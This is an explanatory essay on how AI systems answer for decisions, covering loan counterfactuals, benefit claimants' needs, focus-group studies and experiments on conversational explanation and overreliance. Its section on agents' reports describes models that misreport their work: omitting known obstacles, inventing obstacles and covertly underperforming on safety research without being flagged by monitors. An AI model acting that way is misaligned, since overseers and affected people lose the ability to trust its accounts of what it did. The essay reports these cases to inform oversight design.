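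The result of such a test depends on which similar questions the researchers choose. An observer who knew only that the loan applicant needed $14,000 more could predict what would happen if she earned $40,000 or $50,000, but not what would happen if she had missed no payments. An explanation can also support good predictions without stating the real reason. If a bank's model used postcodes, and people in poorer areas had lower incomes, an observer who believed that the model used income would often guess right, and the applicant would never find out about the postcodes.

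A bank's chatbot will often have to explain a separate scoring model instead of its own answers. Unless it can run that model or read its results, it has no information about how the score was produced and may rely on general knowledge about credit scores instead. Because the scoring model is separate, the bank can check the chatbot's claims automatically. Before the chatbot sends the sentence about $14,000, the bank can run the scoring model with an income of $44,000, and then with slightly less to see whether a smaller rise would have been enough.

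### What agents report about their own work

Agents that carry out long tasks also have to report truthfully what they did, and some recent models have not done this reliably. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model had not accurately disclosed its actions in some tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short partly in how it told users about the work it had done.

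In November OpenAI released two newer models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for demanding projects and Sol for everyday work. Both performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex*, from the French technology site Clubic, gives an example in which the model did not mention that the file it had to edit was missing. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that make such omissions less common.

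GPT-6 Astra had the opposite fault. While using it for safety research, OpenAI's staff noticed that it reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's admission that its monitoring programs did not flag the behaviour as misaligned in most of these sessions.

The father could lose his benefit through either fault. Suppose the agency has an agent look for his trust document, and the folder of scanned letters will not open. If the agent reports that it found no trust document, the report is literally true, but an official who relies on it will refuse the claim. If the agent invents a problem with the archive, the official may wait for a repair that nobody is making. OpenAI's tests show that an organisation should not treat an agent's own summary as proof of what it did. The tests used other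 kinds of work, so they do not show how often an agent handling benefit claims would make such reports.

### Answering from records

The agency could instead have a separate, simpler program answer questions from a log of the agent's actions. Like TalkToModel, this program would insert facts into fixed sentences. The log would contain an entry for the folder that failed to open, and the program would report it even if the agent's own account omitted it. This works only if the agency recorded the log while the agent was acting, as Cranefield and Oren recommend, and if the agent could not edit it. If a language model summarizes the log, it can make the same omissions.

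A log may not contain the reasons for an action, and it will not show that the agent overlooked an option. In those cases, the program would have to reply that it cannot answer. Many people will find that frustrating, but it is better than a guess, and the program could then send the question to a member of staff, as the Edinburgh agent does.

An answer can also match the records and still be wrong, because the records themselves can contain errors. The bank's records contain two missed payments, and its model subtracted 1.2 from the applicant's score because of them. An answer that reported this would pass any test of faithfulness. To be useful to her, it would also have to give the dates of the payments, the lender that reported them and the person who can correct the records.

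Technical tests do not measure whether people can use an answer in this way. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), Mansi, Kim and Riedl asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with different kinds of information. The doctors imagined using software that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined software that assigns students to computing courses. The interviews yielded 60 different actions, which relied on 12 kinds of information. Some of the actions could uncover a mistake, such as opening the patient's record or calling the pharmacist, but others could not. One doctor wanted to see which variables the model had used, but could think of nothing to do with them except trust the software more. That would be a bad result if the software was wrong, and people may trust an explanation just because it is fluent.

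### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

Organisations have reasons to limit what they disclose, some of them good. People who know how a model works can change the features it uses without changing the outcome the organisation cares about. If the bank tells applicants that they need $14,000 more, someone with a wealthy family might have a relative's company pay her that amount as a salary for a few months, which would make her no more likely to repay the loan. Huang and Grote note that such manipulation is easier for already privileged people, so it could increase inequality over time. Explanations may also reveal business secrets, and courts have had to deal with the conflict between explanation and secrecy.

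Some critics add that it is unfair to demand more transparency from software than from the human decision-makers it replaces. Several would rather have independent institutions test models before anyone uses them, or study the models' effects on society as a whole. Huang and Grote answer that these alternatives give the affected person no way to act on her own behalf. They do not say how much cost an organisation should have to accept.

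The costs differ greatly between kinds of disclosure:

| What the bank discloses | Mistakes the applicant could find | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The facts it holds about her | Wrong or outdated facts | Very little, because the formula stays secret |
| One counterfactual that the bank chose | A mistake in the feature it mentions | A hint about how to manipulate the score |
| A few queries of her own | Reliance on a feature she already suspects | Gradual copying of the model |
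| The whole formula | An unreasonable rule or an unlawful feature | Copying and widespread manipulation |

A bank that wants to keep its formula secret therefore has no good reason to withhold the facts it used. Fraud detection is an exception, because a list of suspicious transactions would help a real fraudster avoid suspicion next time. There, an ombudsman or auditor with a duty of confidentiality could instead inspect the list and query the model. Kathryn's case didn't require an intermediary. Bamboo Health could have kept its formula secret while the hospital showed her the prescriptions on her record, and she would have recognised her dogs' medicine.

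## What professionals and the public say they need from answers

A bank can check its answers against its own model, but it has to ask people whether those are the answers they wanted. The Edinburgh project asked people while it worked on the chatbot. In May 2023, while the focus groups were under way, Vallor told the podcast host Riley in *AI & Taking Responsibility* that the project should not rely on philosophical intuitions alone and also had to follow what people "actually think and expect and demand of each other" in health, finance and government.

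### Who took part

Hatherall and colleagues began with 12 scoping conversations, four each in health, government and finance, to learn how organisations were developing and using autonomous systems. They then held 13 interviews, five in health, five in government and three in finance, about people's experience of such systems and the answers they would want. Four focus groups of eight people each then discussed concrete examples. Three were for professionals, one per sector, and the fourth was for the public.

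The Bayes Centre's *Making Systems Answer Project* (2023), a recruitment notice for the professional groups, invited people who knew about or had worked with autonomous systems. It offered a £25 voucher for a 90-minute online discussion of low- and high-stakes cases. The researchers then compared what participants said with the rules that Britain and the European Union were developing, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Regulation of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2024).

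Most of these people are more likely to have to give an answer than to need one. The interviewees, for instance, were chief executives, data scientists, clinicians, researchers, policy advisers and developers. Such people know what an organisation could realistically say, but much of the evidence about what affected people want probably comes from professionals imagining themselves in that position. Clinicians are harder to classify because, as Hatherall and colleagues point out, healthcare blurs the line between using a system and being affected by it. A doctor who refused Kathryn opioids because of a wrong score might want an answer too.

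### The kinds of answer people want

In tentative findings from 2023, Hatherall and colleagues distinguish practical answers about how, reason-based answers about why, and relational answers about who else uses or relies on the system. The project's later analysis of the focus groups, published in January 2025, found that before people consider a system trustworthy, they often also need to know about future actions and how the organisation's values enter the system.

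In this table, the patient's relational question is Hatherall and colleagues' own example, and the other questions are illustrations:

| Kind of answer | A patient might ask | The father refused a benefit might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | How does the program use my test results? | How do I send you the trust document? |
| Reason-based | Why did it rate my case as not urgent? | Why did you count my daughter's money as mine? |
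| Relational | Does my clinician use it often? | Do you treat other trustees like this? |
| Future action | Will anyone check on me if I get worse? | Will you ask for the document first next time? |
| Values | Did you buy it to save money or to find sick people sooner? | Do you mind a wrong refusal as much as a wrong payment? |

The explanation methods researchers have worked on most, such as feature attribution and counterfactuals, mainly help answer the reason-based questions. A chatbot could explain its model perfectly and still not answer any of the others.

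Relational answers mattered more in health. This makes sense because a patient cannot test diagnostic software herself but can find out whether a doctor she trusts relies on it. That is closer to a recommendation than to the relationship Vallor and Vierkant have in mind, in which the person answering can be moved by her distress. Such a recommendation can also mislead, as Yaojun, the vegan with a rare blood disorder, could have learned that the model worked well for most patients, and it would still have been wrong about him.

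An answer about the future is a promise, so it has to come from someone with the authority to keep it. The affected person can later check whether it was kept. The father will know next year whether the agency asked for his document before refusing him. Answers about values are much easier to give insincerely, since any agency can publish a page saying it believes in fairness. The father would learn more if the agency said how many wrongful refusals it will tolerate to prevent one wrongful payment.

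Hatherall and colleagues also found that the organisations recognised that giving answers was important, but had based their ideas of what people wanted on experience from before they used autonomous systems. Anyone who has to write in advance the questions people are likely to ask a chatbot could make the same mistake.

The findings on finance are the most limited, with only three of the 13 interviews. The finance focus group was for people who worked in the field, so a refused borrower could have spoken only in the public group. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues say that a misdiagnosed patient needs different answers from someone wrongly refused a mortgage, but they present this as a reason for the research, not a finding. They are probably right, because a quick correction may give the mortgage applicant most of what they want if it comes before someone else buys the house, while correcting a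 diagnosis does not undo a permanent disability caused by the error.

### When a machine's answer is enough

According to the 2023 findings, affected people will accept answers from a machine when little is at stake, provided the answers are concise and either accurate or accompanied by a clear statement of how accurate they can be. People must also be able to ask questions back, particularly at the start, to find out the extent of the system's knowledge. They seem to want to test the machine before they believe its answers, but a fluent system could pass this test with little knowledge.

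*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports similar views from 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom placed themselves in at least one minority or marginalised group. In late 2024, the participants answered questions about medical AI in interviews or on a long questionnaire. As a thought experiment, they considered DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments. A patient enters symptoms on a tablet while devices measure vital signs such as temperature and blood pressure. DAISY then suggests possible conditions and further tests, which a practitioner approves, changes or rejects.

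All 20 thought it very important to know when they were dealing with AI. One would let automated systems work on their own when the stakes were low, but wanted a human involved in every critical decision. Another did not want to learn about a cancer diagnosis from an AI-generated report with no person there to offer support.

Participants considered more than the stakes. Some would rather tell certain things to a machine because a human doctor might judge them, while another expected arguing a case to be harder with a robot than with a person. They also differed over how much they wanted to know. One wanted full disclosure of the training data and of any political or economic influence on the design, whereas another thought a human should filter sensitive information. No standard letter would satisfy both, which is a fairly good reason to let people ask their own questions.

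Someone also has to decide which cases count as low-stakes, and an organisation might judge this badly. A payment that arrives a week late may seem trivial to a benefits agency, but it may leave the father unable to pay his rent.

### How clinicians answer to one another

For *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) observed clinicians who screen for and treat breast cancer, rather than asking them what they wanted. In the British screening programme the paper describes, two radiologists examined each set of X-rays and wrote brief comments on a shared form. One second reader wrote "BT I think, HRT related", which was enough for another radiologist because clinicians fit their accounts to the people who will read them.

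Larger teams met to plan treatment. The responsible clinician summarised the patient's history, a radiologist presented the images, and a pathologist reported on the tissue samples. The clinician then proposed the next step or discussed it with the others. A surprising result could start a debate, in which the clinicians might question anyone in the room with relevant knowledge, including nurses and administrative staff.

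This is the debate phase of accountability, and these teams went through it routinely. But they met before the patients came to the clinic each day, and the doctors were accountable to one another and to the hospital, using records that would have meant little to a patient. An AI system could fit well into such a meeting and still give patients nothing they could use.

Procter and colleagues also describe radiologists trying out a prototype intended to replace the first reader. A human first reader would have left a comment, but the program marked suspicious areas on the X-rays without giving reasons, so the radiologists had the extra work of supplying them. One dismissed a whole row of marks as on "innocent things". Another recognised a mark near the edge of the film as a kind of mistake the program had made before. They were building theories of the program from its past behaviour, and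 Procter and colleagues think these theories were likely to be partial and inaccurate.

The program did not improve results in practice, and no one adopted it. Procter and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing explanations, but the program also produced many false alarms. The published studies of it date from 2003 to 2010, and present-day screening programs are much more accurate. Procter and colleagues reply that accuracy varies between types of tumour and can change over time, which is difficult to notice if a program gives no explanations. This concern is reasonable, though a hospital could also notice such differences by comparing the program's output with later diagnoses.

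Some professions may be more used to answering for their decisions than others. Ibrahim Habli, a professor at the University of York who appeared with Vallor on Riley's podcast, said that clinicians make ethically sensitive decisions every day, but that engineers asked how often they do so sometimes reply by asking what they did wrong. Habli, an engineer himself, conceded that he might be unfair. If he is right, a complaint that a mediator agent passes to a software developer may get a more defensive reply than one it passes to a doctor.

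### Disagreement about what counts as harm

The 2025 analysis of the focus groups also found that members of the public and professionals differed in what they identified as harm. This could undermine a dialogue before it starts, because an organisation will not offer a remedy for something its staff do not regard as harm.

Townsend and colleagues' interviews suggest that the public might judge medical AI on more than regulators do. Regulators, they write, usually consider patient safety, clinical performance and whether the device works. Participants shared these concerns but also worried about feeling isolated and not being believed. One said that human doctors had disregarded statements about feeling stressed or anxious, and wondered whether AI would do the same. Others expected a system to dismiss them because of their accent or English. Fifteen of the 20 participants named unequal access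 as a significant harm.

A hospital would know how to handle a complaint about a wrong diagnosis. But if a patient complained that the triage program had not believed her, staff might reply that it had put her in the right category and consider the matter closed. She would need someone who accepted that being disbelieved deserved a reply, even though the disbelief had not changed her treatment.

Other worries were about ordinary record-keeping errors. A participant with an identical twin could already open his brother's phone and banking app because facial recognition confused the two. He feared that a hospital system might bring up his brother's records and give him the wrong medication. The loan applicant had much the same problem. Another participant suggested a summary page where patients could check and confirm what they had entered.

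Townsend and colleagues chose their participants for variety, so 15 out of 20 is not an estimate of what the British public thinks. They also asked participants to list harms, so it is unsurprising that everyone named at least three. Only four of the 20 said they did not trust medical AI. Townsend and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAISY, acknowledge that people with little technical knowledge found it hard to imagine using it, so those people's views may have been poorly formed.

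### What benefit claimants ask for

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, already deal with an automated system. Most manage their claims through an online account, and software helps to calculate their payments. The charity Child Poverty Action Group interviewed 28 claimants and 13 welfare rights advisers for *You reap what you code* (2024). It also obtained training materials and data from the government through about 50 freedom of information requests.

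CPAG's *Digitalisation and rights in universal credit* (2024) reports that many claimants liked parts of the online account, which was meant to keep a record of everything about their benefit in one place and in date order. But they had trouble understanding how the government had calculated their payments, and had further problems when it closed a claim. The full report on the research, CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023), explains that claimants need to know the rules and how officials applied them in their own case to decide whether and how to challenge a decision.

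This request is more specific than the "why" in the Edinburgh findings. The father would want to see the steps behind his own refusal so that he could find the one that went wrong. He would have little interest in how many other claimants relied on the system. The claimants' experience also shows that an organisation can give people a complete record and still leave them unable to follow a decision.

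Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024), in *Universal Credit*, analysed 44 interviews with recipients and concluded that the automated system took up their time, cost them money and caused them emotional strain. A dialogue could easily take up more of their time. If an agency answers every question but needs six messages to do it, it has moved some of its work onto the claimant. Vallor made a similar complaint to Riley, that people affected by AI systems now have to monitor them and raise the alarm themselves. Many claimants would presumably rather receive the correct payment than have an excellent conversation about a wrong one. A focus group on answerability might never discover this preference, because it starts by assuming that people want answers.

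Online studies also miss people who are not online. In March and April 2023, researchers for *Qualitative research with Universal Credit telephone claimants* telephoned 30 people who had claimed Universal Credit or managed their claim by phone. Most had a physical or mental health condition and were not working. The researchers posted the thank-you vouchers because most participants had no email address or easy internet access. People without easy internet access could not easily join a discussion on Microsoft Teams, and an online mediator agent would not help them unless it was also available by phone.

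These interviews are about real payments, so they are better evidence of what claimants need than reactions to an invented case, but the samples are small. CPAG campaigns on poverty and may have heard more from people whose claims had gone wrong, so its interviews cannot show how many claimants have these problems. They also cannot show whether a clearer calculation would have led anyone to challenge a decision, or to win.

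### Who people expect to enforce the answers

Townsend and colleagues' participants mostly saw responsibility for medical AI as shared among developers, the organisations that use it, and regulators. They looked mainly to regulators to deal with harm, and 17 of the 20 thought regulation was necessary. They also saw it as a problem that nobody had made clear how to challenge a decision or hold anyone responsible for it. One participant would feel better if a medical regulator had endorsed a system, while another said it would depend on the regulator.

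Professionals also lacked clear answers. The Edinburgh project's 2025 analysis found a significant lack of clarity about what British regulators expect. McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues studied experts' accounts of developing AI for medical devices and describe practical difficulties in fitting new systems into existing governance structures. A hospital trying to answer its patients properly would have to guess how much its regulator required. Reluctant hospitals could also cite this uncertainty as a reason to wait.

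## Experiments on conversational explanation and the chance to appeal

Unlike interviews, experiments can test how an answer affects people. Researchers give some participants a conversational explanation and others a fixed explanation or none, then compare outcomes such as how fairly people feel treated, how well they understand the system, or how often someone corrects a wrong decision.

One of these outcomes can occur without the others. After a polite conversation with the bank, the loan applicant might feel respected and understand her score but still have no loan, because nobody removed the other person's missed payments from her record. If a clerk corrected the record without explaining anything, she would get the loan but might still feel badly treated. Researchers have often measured felt fairness and understanding, but correction is harder to study. Experiments on conversational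 explanation usually come closest to it by counting how often people overrule a system's wrong advice.

Experiments on conversational explanation mostly have participants act as loan officers, while experiments on appeals usually have them act as applicants. This matters because an officer who notices a wrong recommendation can ignore it, whereas an applicant has to persuade someone else to change it.

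### Loan decisions with a conversational assistant

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* ("XAI" means explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people act as loan officers. Each participant judged ten applications from a public dataset, using 11 facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. They first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

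He and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group saw only the recommendation. The other four could also see explanations from the same five methods, including feature attribution, counterfactuals and what-if queries, but got them in different ways:

| Explanations | How participants got them | Self-reliance | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.57 | 62% | 22 minutes |
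| Dashboard | Opened tabs | 0.29 | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted conversation | Clicked on questions | 0.23 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted conversation about their own reasons | Clicked on questions, with prompts about the facts they had relied on | 0.26 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model agent | Typed questions to an agent based on GPT-4 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 minutes |

Self-reliance measures how often participants keep a correct first answer when the AI gives wrong advice. Someone who faced two such cases and gave in once would score 0.5. The AI was wrong about only three of the ten applications, so each participant could face at most three such cases. This makes individual scores crude and the group averages more informative.

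Without explanations, participants kept their correct answers a little more than half the time. All four kinds of explanation significantly lowered this share. The language-model agent also did significantly worse than the dashboard, but the scripted conversations did not. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can increase overreliance, but it does not show that conversation is generally worse than a dashboard.

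Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, even though self-reliance fell so far. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 35% of the time without explanations and 60% of the time with the scripted conversation. These gains roughly cancelled the losses from following wrong advice. Participants would have done better by copying every recommendation, since they averaged 64.5% and the AI scored 70%.

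A bank that checked only its officers' accuracy would therefore notice nothing wrong. But it presumably employs officers to catch the software's mistakes, and the explanations made them worse at this. An officer who had correctly judged the applicant creditworthy might change his mind after the assistant explained, fluently and at length, how much two missed payments had lowered her score.

The paper's abstract states that conversation can produce better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard, but the hypothesis tests do not support the claim about understanding. Participants who used the scripted conversations did not report understanding the system significantly better than those who used the dashboard. He and colleagues also compared the three facts each participant considered most important with the facts that had most influenced the AI. By this more objective measure, the group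 with the language-model agent understood the AI significantly worse than every other group that received explanations.

The evidence on trust is also weak. Compared with no explanation, the dashboard and the scripted conversations made the AI seem more understandable and predictable, but did not significantly change two other measures of trust. The conversations and the dashboard did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three measures. He and colleagues call this partial support for their hypothesis.

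He and colleagues suspect that explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Participants who reported more understanding and trust tended to overrely more, which fits this suspicion. But the study did not measure the illusion directly, and the same pattern might have arisen because some participants trusted machines more to begin with.

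The result for the language-model agent is the most striking, but also the most in need of replication. He and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data, but added this group later as a follow-up. GPT-4 is also an old model now. A current model might explain the recommendation more accurately, or might just be more persuasive.

### When conversation helps people understand

Other experiments have found that conversation improves understanding. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, taught people about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group read all the explanations in a report. The other group chose questions from a list and read the replies in a chat window. Both groups then had to predict the model's outputs without seeing any explanations.

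The group that chose questions predicted the model significantly better. But its members did not feel they understood the model better, and they were no more confident in their predictions. This is the opposite of an illusion of depth, since their understanding improved without their noticing. Both groups had access to the same explanations, so the benefit must have come from how they received them. Having to choose a question may have made people think about what they wanted to know, or the full report may have been too much to take in at once.

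The people whose predictions improved most had asked more questions. They tended to ask first about the facts that most affected the model's output, and then about individual facts. The comparison covered only 15 people who improved a lot and 15 who did not, so it is only weak evidence about how to design such a dialogue.

The main result also applies mostly to attentive people. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 participants but analysed only 107. They excluded, among others, people who justified their predictions with "Work Life Balance", a random value the researchers had added, which the explanations always ranked as least important. This removed careless participants, but it may also have removed some who paid attention and still did not learn from the explanations.

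In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let people ask questions in their own words. They trained a model called EMCEE to discuss explanations of image-recognition software, such as a picture that highlights the areas the software relied on. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20. One group talked to EMCEE, another talked to the model EMCEE was built from, and the third read about the explanations.

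The EMCEE group improved most in comprehension, acceptance and trust. Its members also became better at choosing the best of several AI models from the explanations alone, which is more convincing evidence of useful understanding than a questionnaire. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted explanations that led them to wrong answers. EMCEE also taught people how to read an explanation, which would help a loan officer more than an applicant who was refused a loan.

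*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversation helps people find a model's mistakes, which neither of the experiments above did. The researchers used a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals and deliberately trained it on too little data, so that it made errors such as predicting higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw charts of how each factor affected the predictions. Some could also question a language-model assistant, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers.

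Participants practised on 16 cases, with feedback, and then made predictions for new cases without any assistance:

| | Assistant | Fixed answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 | 121 for the model |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Correct answers about where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

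Both groups beat the model, but no difference between the groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this substantially. But they call the results preliminary, and 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants made only modest use of the help they were offered.

The experiment also does not show that explanations helped anyone outperform the model. Every participant had charts, feedback and some form of assistance, and most people already know that fewer people cycle in very strong wind. The researchers had also warned participants that the model was imperfect, and it did badly on half the practice cases. A loan officer who rarely sees the software fail would have less reason to look for mistakes. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study with a more realistic error rate and a group that gets no assistance.

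These results conflict less than they seem to. Mindlin and colleagues compared a dialogue with a report that presented everything at once, while Kruschel and colleagues compared a dialogue with answers to questions people had often asked in earlier tests. The health workers who did so well with TalkToModel could look up each answer during the test, and the alternative was a complicated dashboard. Conversation may help most when people would otherwise struggle to find what they need. A benefits agency that already sent the father a clear calculation might gain little by adding a chatbot, unless the chatbot could also accept his trust document.

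### Explanations designed to provoke doubt

If explanations make wrong advice more persuasive, designers could try to reduce that effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested which features of an answer make people doubt it. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

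| What Theta provided | Participants who agreed when it was right | Participants who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with the wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but most of that reduction disappeared when Theta gave both an explanation and sources.

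Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, but that was higher than the 24% for those who had sources and did not open them. The people who chose to check may also have been more careful, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and Kim and colleagues had not planned them, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. Still, people could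 notice the contradiction about Brazil only because the explanation included the figures, which is a further reason for a bank to disclose the facts behind a decision.

Explanations may also discourage people from continuing the dialogue. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65% of participants said they were likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. A detailed first reply might satisfy the loan applicant enough that she never asks whose payments the bank is talking about.

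Designers can also provide arguments against the AI's advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Trust strongly affected how doctors responded when the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when their trust was lower. But they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

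Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI add one or two reasons why it might be wrong, but only when a participant's trust was nine or ten. For example, it might suggest bronchitis and then mention another possible diagnosis. At those trust levels, these counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% and increased accuracy by 8–20%. They helped less when the AI always gave them, perhaps because people stop paying attention to a warning that appears every time. When the AI was overconfident, laypeople with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none.

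When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before giving a final answer also reduced overreliance, even though it gave them no new information. Some of the benefit of a counter-explanation might therefore come from the time people take to read it. Displaying a message that the AI was thinking did not help people whose trust was low.

This is the best evidence among these experiments that an assistant can both reduce overreliance and improve decisions. But each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople, and the method would be difficult to use in a bank. Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer people's trust from their behaviour, so the assistant would have to keep asking them how much they trust it. Their participants also learned the correct answer immediately. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant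 would have repaid.

Other warnings have had less success. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems or estimated numbers from images. It tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not make people rely on the advice more appropriately, which would mean rejecting bad advice while still following good advice. Some participants became more confident after making a poor choice about whether to follow the advice.

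In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) go further and propose using a language model as a devil's advocate that challenges both the recommendation and its explanation. For instance, if the explanation were that an applicant needed a higher salary, the model might point out that removing two missed payments would also reverse the refusal, and suggest checking whether the missed payments were really the applicant's. Suh and colleagues suggest instructions for such a model but have not tested them.

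He and colleagues tested a milder version of this idea with their scripted conversation about people's own reasons, which prompted participants to compare the facts behind their first decision with those that mattered to the AI. Its effects on trust and reliance did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary scripted conversation. People who compare their reasons with a machine's may be as likely to abandon a good reason as a bad one.

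Suh and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A bank that chose software by asking its loan officers which version they liked could easily pick the one that makes them worst at catching mistakes.

### What people judged by a system consider fair

The people affected by a decision are mostly absent from these experiments, even in some research on fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led non-experts to make fairer parole decisions. Fairer decisions could benefit prisoners, but the result does not show whether prisoners would feel fairly treated or could challenge a refusal.

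In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) studied whether the style of explanation affected how just algorithmic decisions seemed to people in several scenarios. Across three experiments, style mattered mainly when participants saw more than one. When they saw the same style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanation. A refused applicant normally gets one explanation for one decision and has nothing to compare it with, so experiments that show people several explanations side by side may exaggerate how much the style would matter to her.

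Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used an invented loan decision to compare the effects of explanations, human oversight and contestability, the chance to challenge a decision. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, report that people in this study valued explanations and contestability, but that adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair they considered the decision. Applicants may have seen little use in a supervisor they could not contact.

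According to Wang and colleagues, a 2022 study by Lyons and others, *What's the appeal?*, found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. That matters for the Edinburgh mediator agent, because its designers set no deadline for a human reply, and even an excellent reviewer may reply too late to help someone who is about to lose a house.

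People generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023), people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Lyons and colleagues attribute this to a belief that a human is easier to influence, and so more likely to give them the result they want. If so, the preference is weak evidence that human reviewers correct more mistakes, because an applicant with a bad case also has a reason to want a reviewer she can influence.

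The reviewer's qualities could matter too. A follow-up study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), examined how fairness judgements depend on the ability, benevolence and integrity of the human decision-makers involved. An applicant usually cannot observe these qualities in a bank's staff and may have to judge them from one letter or telephone call.

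### Job seekers' choices between hiring systems

Most earlier studies of applicants kept the system's accuracy the same, so they could not show whether people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes. Wang and colleagues varied both accuracy and the chance to appeal. They recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States and gave each eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems differed at random in six ways: who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection, or an independent audit for bias.

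This method is called a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes the probability that people choose a system, averaged over all the others:

| Feature | Increase in the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 points |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | 28.5 points |
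| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 points |
| Human review after rejection (appeal) | 15.6 points |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Offering an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen from roughly 42% to 58%. Job seekers valued an appeal somewhat more than an explanation and more than twice as much as an audit. The preference for appeals over audits fits Huang and Grote's point that testing a model gives the affected person no way to act on her own behalf. Putting a human in charge mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds.

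A human decision-maker may help applicants less than they expect. Participants in the study by He and colleagues were also human decision-makers, and they usually abandoned correct answers after seeing an explanation of wrong advice. Wang and colleagues cite other research in which human reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check. Job seekers chose between descriptions such as "human decides", from which they could not tell how independently that person would think.

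The result about appeals and mistakes is more surprising, because people who wanted an appeal in order to correct mistakes should have valued it more in the less accurate system. Suppose 100 qualified people apply for jobs, and appeals would reverse half of the system's mistaken rejections. Appeals would then help five people if the system wrongly rejected 10, and 15 if it wrongly rejected 30.

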